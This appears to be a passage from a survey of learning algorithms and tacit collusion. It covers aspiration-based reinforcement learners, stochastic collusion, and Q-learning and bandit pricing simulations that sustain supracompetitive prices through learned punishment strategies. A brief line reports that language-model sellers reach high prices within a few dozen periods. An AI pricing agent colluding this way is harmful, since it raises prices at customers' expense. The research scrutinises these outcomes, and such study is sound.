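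Hassan and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't really cover this third game. It relies on an older result that assumes a single resting point, and it concerns expected strategies. If half the runs end near 1 and half near 0, the expected probability is about one half, which describes neither group. The table of errors for this game also contains several exact zeros. They attribute these to rounding that locked the learners in, but their rule can't raise a probability above p_max, so a mistake in the program or the table seems more likely.

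### Why instability is not collusion

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have nothing to collude over. Their payoffs always add up to the same total, so no outcome is better for both than the equilibrium. If A and B lock into matching coins, A wins every round and B loses every round, which is a failure to learn. Two sellers who compete for a fixed number of customers at a fixed price also have nothing to collude over. Once they can raise the price, they can gain jointly at their customers' expense, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

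Cycling by itself doesn't raise profits in those other games either. Over a full loop of the mean dynamics, every action's probability returns to its starting value, so each action earns, on average, the player's average payoff. With two players, the opponent's mixture also averages to the equilibrium mixture over the loop. Each player therefore earns its Nash payoff on average, though its payoff rises and falls along the way.

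*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that noise drives learners to extremes in games like matching pennies, but that they stay concentrated around the equilibrium in games such as Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce.

In the mixed-equilibrium game that Hassan and colleagues tested, both players could earn more than they do at the equilibrium. A earns about 0.47 and B about 0.37 there, but they would earn 0.5 and 0.6 if both always chose their second action, although A could then get 0.6 by switching. The learners' average strategies approached the equilibrium, not this better outcome. Barriers also prevent accidental collusion between the two sellers from the earlier example. With p_max = 0.99 and small steps, the mean dynamics take them to a point where each charges the high price only about 1% of the time.

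## Simulations and proofs for learners with aspirations: cooperation in social dilemmas

Under reward-inaction, every positive payoff strengthens the action that brought it. Each time two sellers both price low and earn 0.25, they become more likely to price low again, although they could earn 0.75. A learner with an aspiration level becomes less likely to repeat an action when its payoff falls below that level. If both sellers aspire to 0.5, earning 0.25 from pricing low makes each less likely to do it again.

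### The Bush–Mosteller rule with an aspiration level

Bush and Mosteller's model of animal learning allowed for punishment as well as reward. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used a version that first turns each payoff into a stimulus s between −1 and 1:

s = (payoff − aspiration level) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and the aspiration level)

Let p be the probability of the action just taken and b the step size (this literature calls it the learning rate). The update then has two branches:

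- If the payoff reaches the aspiration level, p becomes p + b s (1 − p).
- If the payoff falls short, p becomes p + b s p, which is lower than before because s is negative.

With an aspiration level of zero and payoffs from 0 to 1, the second branch never applies and the rule is reward-inaction. The learner uses only its own action and payoff, plus the range of possible payoffs, which it needs for scaling.

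The table applies the rule to the two sellers, with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5.

| What happened | Seller's payoff | Stimulus | Seller's probability of pricing high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both priced high | 0.75 | 0.5 | moves a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Both priced low | 0.25 | −0.5 | moves a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Seller undercut its rival | 1 | 1 | halves |
| Rival undercut the seller | 0 | −1 | halves |

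When the two prices match, even at the low price, both sellers become more likely to price high. When the prices differ, both become less likely to price high, because the seller who priced low earned a good profit and the one who priced high earned nothing. Sellers who start out equally likely to price high therefore remain equally likely to do so.

### Stochastic collusion

Macy and Flache simulated this rule in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Among other cases, they studied at length a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The aspiration level was 2 and the step size was 0.5. The payoffs are four times the sellers' payoffs, but the scaling of the stimulus removes this difference. In some of the experiments, every run ended in lasting cooperation.

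Macy and Flache called the mechanism stochastic collusion. Mutual defection leaves both players below their aspirations, so neither settles on it. Their behaviour keeps changing until, by chance, they both cooperate several times in a row. Each round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely, and eventually the players almost stop defecting.

A few plays worked out by hand show how the sellers' probabilities wander and how they can escape toward cooperation. Each seller starts with a 0.5 probability of pricing high. Both price low, and this probability rises to 0.63 for each. Then one undercuts the other, and it falls to 0.31. Both price low again, and it rises to 0.48. If they then happen to price high three times in a row, it climbs to 0.61, 0.71 and 0.78, which gives a 61% chance that both will price high on the next play.

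Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model because the original results puzzled them. The rule can never raise a probability to 1, so defection should always remain possible, yet Macy and Flache reported runs that had "locked" into cooperation. A run that reaches 1 must have departed from the rule, perhaps through rounding in the computer. But the players can cooperate forever even if their probability of cooperating never reaches 1, just as reward-inaction learners can lock in by accident. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting probability of cooperation of 0.9, the chance that neither player ever defects is about 44%.

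In the long run, though, the two rules differ. Reward-inaction learners can lock into any combination of actions that gives both some reward. With the aspirations used here, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so a pair that fails to lock into it goes back to varying its actions and gets another chance. In a 2007 companion paper, Izquierdo and colleagues proved that with these payoffs and aspirations the players converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1.

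The sellers stay at the high price because they hardly ever try anything else, not because of any threat. Even so, a rival that always priced low against such a learner would not profit in the long run. With small steps, the learner would come to price high on about 41% of plays, so the rival would average 0.56, compared with 0.75 from keeping the high price. The rule deters this kind of undercutting by accident, since the learner never sees the rival's price and would react the same way to low payoffs from any other cause.

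### Why slow learners may never get there

The mean dynamics for two equally inclined sellers follow from the table. If p is the probability that each prices high, then

dp/dt = (1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²)

The expected movement is zero at p = 1 and at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. It is upwards below 0.37 and downwards between 0.37 and 1. Macy and Flache call the point at 0.37 a self-correcting equilibrium and mutual cooperation a self-reinforcing one.

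Near full cooperation, p falls on average, even though the players eventually end up cooperating fully. At p = 0.99 and with a step size of 0.5, the prices match on 98% of plays, and p then rises by 0.0025. On the other 2%, p falls by almost 0.5. The average change is negative, but in most runs only the small gains occur, and p moves closer to 1, where the large loss is even rarer.

The time players take to escape from 0.37 depends heavily on the step size. Starting from even odds, the chance that their prices match on every play from then on is about 3% for a step size of 0.5, about 0.08% for 0.25, and about three in ten trillion for 1/16. A pair can also succeed with a few mismatches along the way, so the wait is shorter than these figures suggest. In the simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, nearly all pairs with a step size of 0.5 were almost certain to cooperate after 512 plays. With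 a step size of 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 plays.

The theorem about eventual cooperation therefore has little practical meaning for slow learners. They still do better than at the Nash equilibrium, averaging 0.43 each around the self-correcting point, compared with 0.25 when both always price low. Moderate collusion can occur without lock-in because sellers who find the low price unsatisfactory keep leaving it.

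Learning under the Roth–Erev rule slows down by itself. In its basic form, the rule keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action and chooses actions in proportion to their totals, so a payoff of 1 changes the probabilities less as the totals grow. If the totals add up to 1 at the start and the average payoff is 0.5, they add up to 16 after thirty plays, and a payoff of 1 then has the same effect as a reward-inaction update with a step size of 1/17. Psychologists call this slowing the power law of learning.

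Flache and Macy, in *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning* (2002), put the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev rules into a common model and found stochastic collusion under both. Timing matters much more for a Roth–Erev learner, because its steps shrink as it learns. With steps of 1/16, the Bush–Mosteller pairs did not cooperate for two million plays, and a Roth–Erev learner's steps may be that small within a few dozen plays. Whether a Roth–Erev pair cooperates should therefore depend largely on luck in the early plays.

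According to Izquierdo and colleagues, many people learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the usual reinforcement models failed to reproduce. Erev and Roth (2001) traced the failure to the set of actions the models could choose from. Their model reproduced the cooperation once it could learn strategies such as tit-for-tat (do what the other player did last time) instead of single moves. Similarly, Norman's Cross learners became collusive when their actions were pricing rules.

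### Aspirations, mistakes, luck and group size

Stochastic collusion requires that mutual cooperation satisfy both players and that mutual defection satisfy neither. The sellers' aspiration level must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.75.

If the sellers aspire to more than they earn when both price high, even that payoff counts as a punishment, and they don't settle on any combination of prices. With an aspiration level of 0.875, for example, the mean dynamics come to rest where each seller prices high 43% of the time and earns about 0.47.

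Learners with an aspiration level below 0.25 can lock into either the high or the low price. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the equivalent of an aspiration level of 0.125, with a step size of 0.5. Players who initially cooperated with probability 0.9 ended in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and in mutual defection about 30% of the time.

They then let the players make occasional mistakes. With this low aspiration level, only mutual defection appeared to be stochastically stable. A single mistaken defection can break up cooperation, because the defector gets a high payoff and the cooperator a low one. A single mistaken cooperation during mutual defection leads to the same payoffs, but there they encourage both players to defect.

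With the aspiration level back at 0.5, mistakes do less damage to fast learners. If each seller errs once in a thousand plays, a mistake interrupts the high price about every 500 plays. With a step size of 0.5, the pair takes a little over a hundred plays to return to the high price, by a rough calculation, so prices are high most of the time. With a step size of 0.25, Izquierdo and colleagues found that the return usually takes a large number of plays.

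Random payoffs harm collusion more than mistakes do. So far the sellers have received a steady 0.75 at the joint high price. If they instead receive 1 on three-quarters of plays and 0 on the rest, a quarter of plays punish the high price, and the sellers can never lock in to it. The rule is then the same as reward-penalty, and its mean dynamics come to rest where each seller prices high 39% of the time and earns 0.45. Lasting stochastic collusion therefore needs payoffs that stay above the aspiration level, which a seller with fluctuating demand may not have.

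Larger groups have more trouble starting to cooperate. If each player cooperates with probability one half, two players both cooperate on one play in four, but ten players all cooperate on only one play in 1,024. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* studies Bush–Mosteller learners who each play with their neighbours in a network, where a cooperator pays a cost to give others a benefit. It finds that keeping the same neighbours promotes cooperation only if the benefit is large relative to the cost and the number of neighbours. Shuffling the network removes the effect.

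Changing partners can help a different kind of learner cooperate. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, studied players who see the previous round and adjust their strategies in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Most fixed pairs learned to defect. When 1,000 players met new partners at random, the average payoff first fell and then rose until everyone cooperated. This result does not apply to the two sellers, because these players can respond directly to a partner's defection and the Bush–Mosteller learner cannot.

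### Aspirations that follow experience

A fixed aspiration level of 0.5 is a questionable assumption, because the modeler has to choose a number between the low-price and high-price payoffs. Economists asked what happens if players form their aspirations from experience.

In the model in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1996), a player repeats its last action unless the payoff fell below its aspiration level, in which case it switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The aspiration level moves slowly towards the payoffs received and occasionally trembles. The published version (Ray, Karandikar and colleagues, 1998) proves that if aspirations change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

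The example of the sellers suggests why this may be so. Suppose both price low and have come to aspire to 0.25. A tremble raises A's aspiration, so 0.25 no longer satisfies A, and it tries the high price. A earns nothing and soon switches back, but meanwhile B has earned 1, which has gradually raised its aspiration too. The low price now satisfies neither seller, and both keep switching until they happen to price high together.

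A tremble can also disturb the high price. A undercuts, B earns nothing and cuts its price as well, and both earn 0.25 again. But their aspirations are still close to 0.75, so they keep switching and return to the high price long before their aspirations adjust to the low one. If aspirations fell quickly, the sellers could settle for 0.25. Because aspirations adjust slowly and trembles are rare, the first move away from the low price may take a very long time.

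Aspirations that followed experience worked less well in Macy and Flache's simulations, where they did not settle in the workable range. This doesn't conflict with the economists' proofs, because the simulations and the proofs concern different rules. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the proofs assume inertia, a bias towards repeating the latest action, which the Bush–Mosteller rule lacks.

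Firms may also take their aspirations from other markets. Dixon (2000) supposes an economy of many markets with a few firms each, in which managers must earn at least the average profit across the economy. Under fairly general assumptions, this pushes the firms in every market towards collusion in the long run. If half the markets are at the high price and half at the low, the low-price firms earn less than the average and have to try something else. Each market that reaches the high price raises the average, which makes low profits less acceptable everywhere.

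### A rule that finds the highest total payoff

Engineers have designed learning rules specifically to reach the collective optimum. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents one motivated by wind farms. Each turbine slows the wind for others in ways that engineers understand poorly, and if every turbine maximizes its own power, the farm as a whole produces less than it could.

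Each player stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. With payoffs at least 0 and below 1, a small experimentation rate ε and a constant c larger than the number of players, the rule works as follows:

- A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another.
- If its action and payoff both match the benchmarks, it remains content. If either differs, the new pair becomes the benchmark. The player is then content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise discontent.
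- A discontent player chooses completely at random. After each play it becomes content with probability ε^(1−u).

A high payoff is therefore much more likely than a low one to end the random search. The probability that several players settle together is the product of their individual probabilities, so the exponents add up to the number of players minus their total payoff. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε goes to zero, only the combinations with the highest total payoff are stochastically stable, whether or not they are Nash equilibria.

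Their example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1/2 each for mutual cooperation and 1/3 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two discontent players who both cooperate accept that outcome with probability ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/2) = ε. For every other combination, the probability is ε^(4/3). Once accepted, all four combinations last about equally long, so players spend roughly ε^(−1/3) times as much time in mutual cooperation as in any other combination.

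That advantage is small unless ε is tiny. With ε = 0.001, mutual cooperation is ten times as common as each alternative and occurs about 77% of the time. But content players then experiment with a probability of at most one in a million, so a pair stuck in mutual defection waits at least 500,000 plays on average for its first experiment. Raising the share of cooperation to 97% requires ε = 0.000001 and a wait of at least half a trillion plays. Because c must exceed the number of players, larger groups wait even longer.

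The theorem also requires that no part of the group be unaffected by what the rest do. Marden and colleagues give a counterexample in which one player's payoff depends only on its own action. That player settles on the action that gives it 1/2 instead of 1/4, even though the other action would allow a total payoff of 1 instead of 3/4.

As with stochastic collusion, the players don't observe each other and the rule contains no instruction to punish. If one player experiments with defection, the other's payoff falls to zero, and that other player almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. With ε = 0.001, the pair typically spends around a thousand plays in this state, earning 0.375 each instead of 0.5. A rival that always defected would average about 0.36 in the long run. The rule therefore makes lasting defection earn less than cooperation, though its designers intended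 the random choice only to restart the search.

A later algorithm, in *Achieving Pareto Optimality In Games Via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), also converges to the exact optimum and has a guarantee on speed. Its expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, so the regret after a million plays is about twice the regret after a thousand. However, every agent must send a one-bit signal each round indicating whether it is satisfied. Players who send such signals are no longer independent learners, and for two competing sellers the signal would be a form of communication.

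### Aspirations that lead back to the Nash equilibrium

The content-and-discontent rule depends on exact payoffs. If demand fluctuates, a seller's payoff differs from its benchmark on almost every play, so the seller keeps becoming discontent needlessly. Chasparis designed aspiration-based perturbed learning automata partly to cope with such noise. Like reward-inaction learners, these automata keep a probability for each action, so a single unusual payoff has little effect. They also occasionally choose an action at random.

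The reinforcement depends on the aspiration level ρ, a slow running average of past payoffs. If the payoff u is at least ρ, the player reinforces its action by u, as usual. Otherwise it reinforces the action by the larger of u + ζ(u − ρ) and a small floor h, where ζ sets how much a shortfall reduces the reinforcement. A payoff below the aspiration level still strengthens the action, but by less. The player needs no information beyond its own payoffs.

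In a social dilemma, this small change from Bush and Mosteller reverses the result. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* proves that with small steps and small bounded noise, the stochastically stable states are the pure Nash equilibria. The proof covers games with positive payoffs in which, from every combination of actions, some sequence of self-interested switches leads to a pure equilibrium. The sellers' game qualifies after a small constant is added to the payoffs, so both sellers end up at the low price. If one of them trembles to the low price while both are pricing high, its payoff exceeds its aspiration, and the low price gets the full reinforcement. Once both are pricing low, their aspirations fall to the payoff from that price, and nothing then drives them away from it.

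Aspirations can still help players choose between equilibria. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) showed this for the earlier stag hunt, in which players get 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If their choices differ, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 3. Leaving out the common step size, the earlier formula gives a resistance of 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.58, for moving from A to B and 1/1 + 1/5, or 1.2, for moving back. Players without aspirations therefore favour B, the worse equilibrium.

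With a large enough ζ, the first move away from either equilibrium gets only the floor reinforcement h. The resistances become 1/h + 1/4 for leaving A and 1/h + 1/5 for leaving B, so A is now the stable choice. But the players also become much slower to leave B. With a step size of 0.1, a player who trembles from B to A has about a one-in-a-million chance of repeating A forever if it gets the full reinforcement of 1. If it gets only h = 0.1, that chance is about one in 10⁷⁰.

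## Simulated markets: prices set by independent reinforcement learners

Norman's Cross learners picked their collusive pricing rule from a ready-made list. In most of the simulated markets behind today's debate, each seller starts with a set of possible prices and a record of what everyone charged last time, and has to build its own rule by trial and error.

### Competing on price or on quantity

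In Bertrand competition, one of economists' two standard models of a market with a few sellers, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. If two firms sell identical products at the same cost, the one with even a slightly lower price gets every customer, so the equilibrium price equals the cost of production. If customers see the products as different, a firm that charges a little more keeps some of its customers, and equilibrium prices stay above cost.

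In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. If both cut their output to 1/4, the price would be 1/2 and each would earn 1/8. A collusive outcome therefore means high prices in a Bertrand market and low output in a Cournot market.

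Learning automata were setting prices in simulations by the 1970s. El-Fattah's *A Model of Many Goal-Oriented Stochastic Automata* simulated three sellers with two or three possible prices each. Twelve buyers followed fixed rules. Each had 150 to spend, compared two sellers at random and tended to choose the cheaper. A seller that took in more money than its stock was worth moved towards its next higher price, and one that took in less moved towards its next lower price. After 100 steps, the first seller charged 140 instead of 100 about 95% of the time. With only seven buyers, this fell to 61%. The sellers tried to match demand to their stock rather than earn as much as possible, so their high prices reflect scarcity, not collusion.

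### Q-learning

Most later simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. Instead of action probabilities, a Q-learner stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. In a pricing game, the state is usually the list of prices that all sellers charged in the previous period. After charging price a and earning profit π, the learner arrives in a new state s′ and updates one entry in its table:

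new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in state s′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much the learner values the next period relative to this one.

The two sellers from the earlier examples have α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If both price high forever, earning 0.75 each per round, the true value of pricing high is 0.75/(1 − 0.95) = 15. Suppose a seller's estimate for pricing high after both priced high is 10, and this is its highest estimate for any price in that situation. One more round of high prices moves the estimate to 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (0.75 + 0.95 × 10), or about 10.04. The estimate takes around 214 such rounds to reach 14.

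The learner usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state, but with probability ε it picks a price at random. An automaton experiments by drawing from its own action probabilities, whereas a Q-learner's designer sets ε separately.

Remembering past prices makes collusive strategies possible. If two sellers each choose between two prices and remember only the last round, there are four states and 16 possible rules. One of these is the trigger strategy, which sets the high price only if both sellers did so last time. Because a Q-learner stores long-run values, it can weigh the immediate gain from undercutting against the lower profits that follow. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment is guaranteed to find the best rule. That guarantee does not hold when a rival is also learning, because the environment is then no longer fixed. Guarantees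 for learning automata fail for the same reason.

In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners play a repeated Cournot game. The learners produced less than at the Nash equilibrium, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that output fell even further when the learners had no memory and ignored the future. Such learners cannot punish a rival and would gain nothing by doing so, which suggests that they failed to find their best action.

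### Fifteen prices and a one-period memory

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether high prices in such markets come from strategies or from mistakes. They simulated Bertrand competition between two sellers whose products customers see as different. Each seller has a cost of 1 per unit, and the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

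The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula is the logit demand model, which economists also use to study real industries. The table gives its two benchmarks.

| | One-shot Nash equilibrium | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Customers per seller | 47% | 36% |
| Profit per seller | 0.223 | 0.338 |

The sellers chose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered both prices from the previous period, so each seller's table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The probability of a random price in period t was e^(−βt), so the sellers began by choosing entirely at random and experimented less over time. With β = 0.000004, the value in the main experiment, the probability was still 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

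Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as settled once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions settled, taking about 400,000 periods when exploration was brief and several million when it was long.

They measured the result with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

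The index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at monopoly. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the 10,000 combinations and was 85% in the main experiment. Because profits change little near the monopoly price, the index overstates how close prices came to that level. If both sellers charged the same steady price, an index of 85% would correspond to a price of about 1.77, roughly 65% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

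Further simulations changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost halved | 76% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

Short-sighted sellers should not collude, and those in the last row earned little more than at the Nash equilibrium. Sellers without memory also earned little more than that. The index can reach about 12% without collusion because the exact Nash price isn't on the list of 15. Unlike Waltman and Kaymak's learners, these sellers priced nearly competitively when punishment was impossible.

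### Forcing a price cut

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a session settle, then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. Both sellers otherwise followed the rules they had learned.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.58. By the demand formula, its profit rises from 0.323 to about 0.355 in that period. In the next period both charge about 1.55 on average, which would give each a profit of about 0.25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

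After a small forced price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment, because a system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not do it. None of the sellers learned the trigger strategy, in which punishment is permanent. A single random experiment would have ended cooperation under that strategy, so rules that restart cooperation are more likely to survive the learning period.

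den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that a price war followed by recovery doesn't prove that the sellers' strategies are in equilibrium. In their counterexample, seller A prices low only after it has undercut B, and B prices low only after A has undercut it. If A has to undercut once, both price low for one period and then return to the high price, and A has lost money. Yet B could undercut A in every period, because A never reacts to being undercut.

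Forcing B to cut its price would expose the gap, so testing both sellers would catch this example. Calvano and colleagues could also read each program's complete rule, which allowed a stronger check: they calculated the best possible reply to it. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither seller could have earned more by behaving differently, and the profit index in those sessions was again 85%. At such prices at least one seller can always gain immediately by changing its price, so only the rival's later reaction can make the change unprofitable. These sessions therefore involve collusive strategies, although punishing was rarely the best choice for the punisher in every possible state. The other half came close to equilibrium, with average losses of a fraction of a percent.

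### Taking turns, or ignoring the rival

Competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and a seller needs to track only its rival's current price. With 15 possible prices, its table would have 225 entries, instead of the 3,375 needed to track both sellers' prices.

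When the sellers had few possible prices, they often reached collusive equilibria with punishments. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the decline restarted. Klein notes that petrol prices often follow this pattern. The cycles were generally not equilibria, but they kept average prices above the competitive level. The number of possible prices can thus affect whether the same learner develops a collusive strategy or only produces a collusive outcome.

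In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai model sellers as bandit learners, which, like learning automata, observe only their own prices and profits, not their rival's. Each seller uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, charging the price with the highest sum of average past profit and a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried.

Suppose the two sellers both follow UCB, and neither knows it has a rival. Payoffs are steady, and both sellers try the high price first and the low price second. Each has then recorded 0.75 for the high price and 0.25 for the low one. Because their records are identical, they make the same choice in every later period. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither discovers that undercutting pays 1, and both price high nearly all the time.

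Noise can break the link by making the two records differ. In Hansen and colleagues' demand model, sales depend on both sellers' prices and a random error, and a seller can't tell the error from a change in its rival's price. Long-run prices were close to the Nash equilibrium when there was a lot of noise, but were higher when there was little, and could then reach the monopoly level.

Klein suspects that the high prices reached by sellers using UCB may be as fragile as an older result for Cournot markets, in which each firm keeps changing its output in the same direction while its profit rises and reverses when its profit falls. Two such firms can move together to the joint optimum, but Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2015) showed that small changes in the payoffs prevent this. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the UCB result is so fragile, since high prices may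 persist even when UCB breaks ties with a little randomness. In other simulations, most common bandit algorithms reached competitive prices, and high prices appeared only when all sellers ran the same symmetric version of certain algorithms, including UCB.

### How long the training takes

At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' parameter range, training took an average of 850,000 periods, which would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted profit. During those 165 periods the programs price almost entirely at random.

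Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 prices are above the Nash price. Two sellers who always chose at random would earn 0.280 each, a profit index of 50%. Den Boer and colleagues found that if the prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, random sellers would earn only 0.172, compared with 0.223 at the Nash equilibrium. A firm would therefore gain from the program early on only because of the list of prices it started with.

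The calculation of 165 periods depends on how long a period is. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 per five minutes values a profit one hour away at about half its face value, which no real firm does. When periods are short, the discount factor should be very close to 1, so later profits count. But Q-learning works badly with discount factors that high. When den Boer and colleagues moved the discount factor towards 1 in a market with two prices, the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria fell to zero.

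The two-price market also shows why learning is slow. It has only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could find all the equilibria. There are three: always pricing low, and two collusive ones, the trigger strategy and "win-stay, lose-shift", which prices high if the two prices matched last time and low if they differed. (The aspiration learners in the previous section tended toward the same rule after each play.) Neither collusive strategy is an equilibrium while the rival still experiments a lot, because a seller's restraint then has too little effect on what the rival does next.

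In the table, a lower β means exploration fades more slowly. The second column gives the first period in which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, and the third gives the share of runs that ended in one of the two collusive equilibria.

| β | Earliest period | Runs ending in collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
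| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Learners that stop exploring early rarely learn to collude, while those that explore longer collude about half the time. At β = 0.0001, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time in the long run, but only 43% of runs reached a collusive equilibrium. Much of the high pricing therefore came from strategies that were not in equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their programs learn slowly. They answered that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete, that firms could train programs before using them, and that financial markets trade fast enough for millions of periods to pass in days. They also expected other algorithms to learn faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that language-model sellers, at least, reach high prices within a few dozen periods.

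### Strangers and better programs

Training in advance helps only if it prepares a program for rivals it has never met. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained sellers with new partners and switching off random exploration. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned applied only to their old partner. The index then rose again, and the sellers settled at a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original time. Den Boer and colleagues answer that this is still far too long for a firm with a discount factor of 0.95. They add that a firm can't learn its customers' demand without selling to them.

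The new partners still used the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had argued that programs which grossly fail to optimize would not last in a market, and den Boer and colleagues used this argument against Q-learning. They had Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores rivals' prices and gradually favours whichever of its own prices have earned more. The table gives a seller's profit index over the whole run, including the learning period, with a discount factor of 0.9999 per period.

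| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever program its rival uses, yet both sellers earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. The choice of software is therefore a social dilemma too. Firms might keep each other on Q-learning by monitoring each other's software and threatening to switch, but the collusion would then be between managers rather than programs. With a discount factor of 0.95, sellers earn almost the same with either program because neither has time to learn.

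In the original experiment the sellers also started at the same moment with the same parameters, price list and initial table. Calculating that table requires the full profit function, which the sellers supposedly don't know. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in June 2026, concludes that so much synchronization suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It accepts that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. It leaves open whether other algorithms could learn them in practice.

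### Feedback and exploration

A seller using Q-learning updates only its value estimate for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied sellers that also work out what every other price would have earned. According to den Boer and colleagues, these sellers learn faster and reach competitive prices.

The example of the two sellers again shows why this might happen. When both price high, an ordinary learner records only its own payoff of 0.75. A learner that also evaluates the low price records that it would have earned 1, so it notices the gain from undercutting without having to try it. If the two UCB sellers had evaluated the low price this way, they could not have remained unaware of that gain. But a real firm needs a reasonable estimate of demand to calculate what it would have earned at another price.

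Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, that Asker and colleagues' sellers that learn only from the price they charged explore mechanically, while those in earlier studies explored at random. They maintain that such sellers do learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random. A result in their 2020 paper suggests that the distinction matters. In one variant, the sellers started with very high estimates for every price and never chose at random. They moved to another price as each one they tried earned less than estimated, and they ended up colluding almost perfectly. The profit index does not show whether a strategy or a lack of experience produced that result.

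Abada and Lambin suspect that too little exploration explains many "seemingly collusive outcomes", and they distrust tests based on a one-period price cut. Most of the evidence from the main Bertrand market is against the exploration explanation. Calvano and colleagues found that longer exploration produced more equilibrium play and, up to a point, tended to raise profits. In Abada and Lambin's own two-price market, slower exploration raised the share of collusive equilibria from 1% to 55%. Too little exploration remains a good explanation for sellers that stop experimenting early, much as lock-in is for reward-inaction learners with large steps.

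Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found two causes of high profits in simulated financial markets where learning programs trade on private information. When random trading posed little risk and many investors paid no attention to information, the programs kept their profits high with price-trigger strategies. Under other conditions, profits stayed high because of a bias in how the programs learned.

### Electricity markets and three tests for collusion

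In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for collusion in a market where limited power line capacity can also raise prices. When the lines into an area are full, a local generator may have to run no matter how much it charges, so it can profit from a high bid without help from its rivals.

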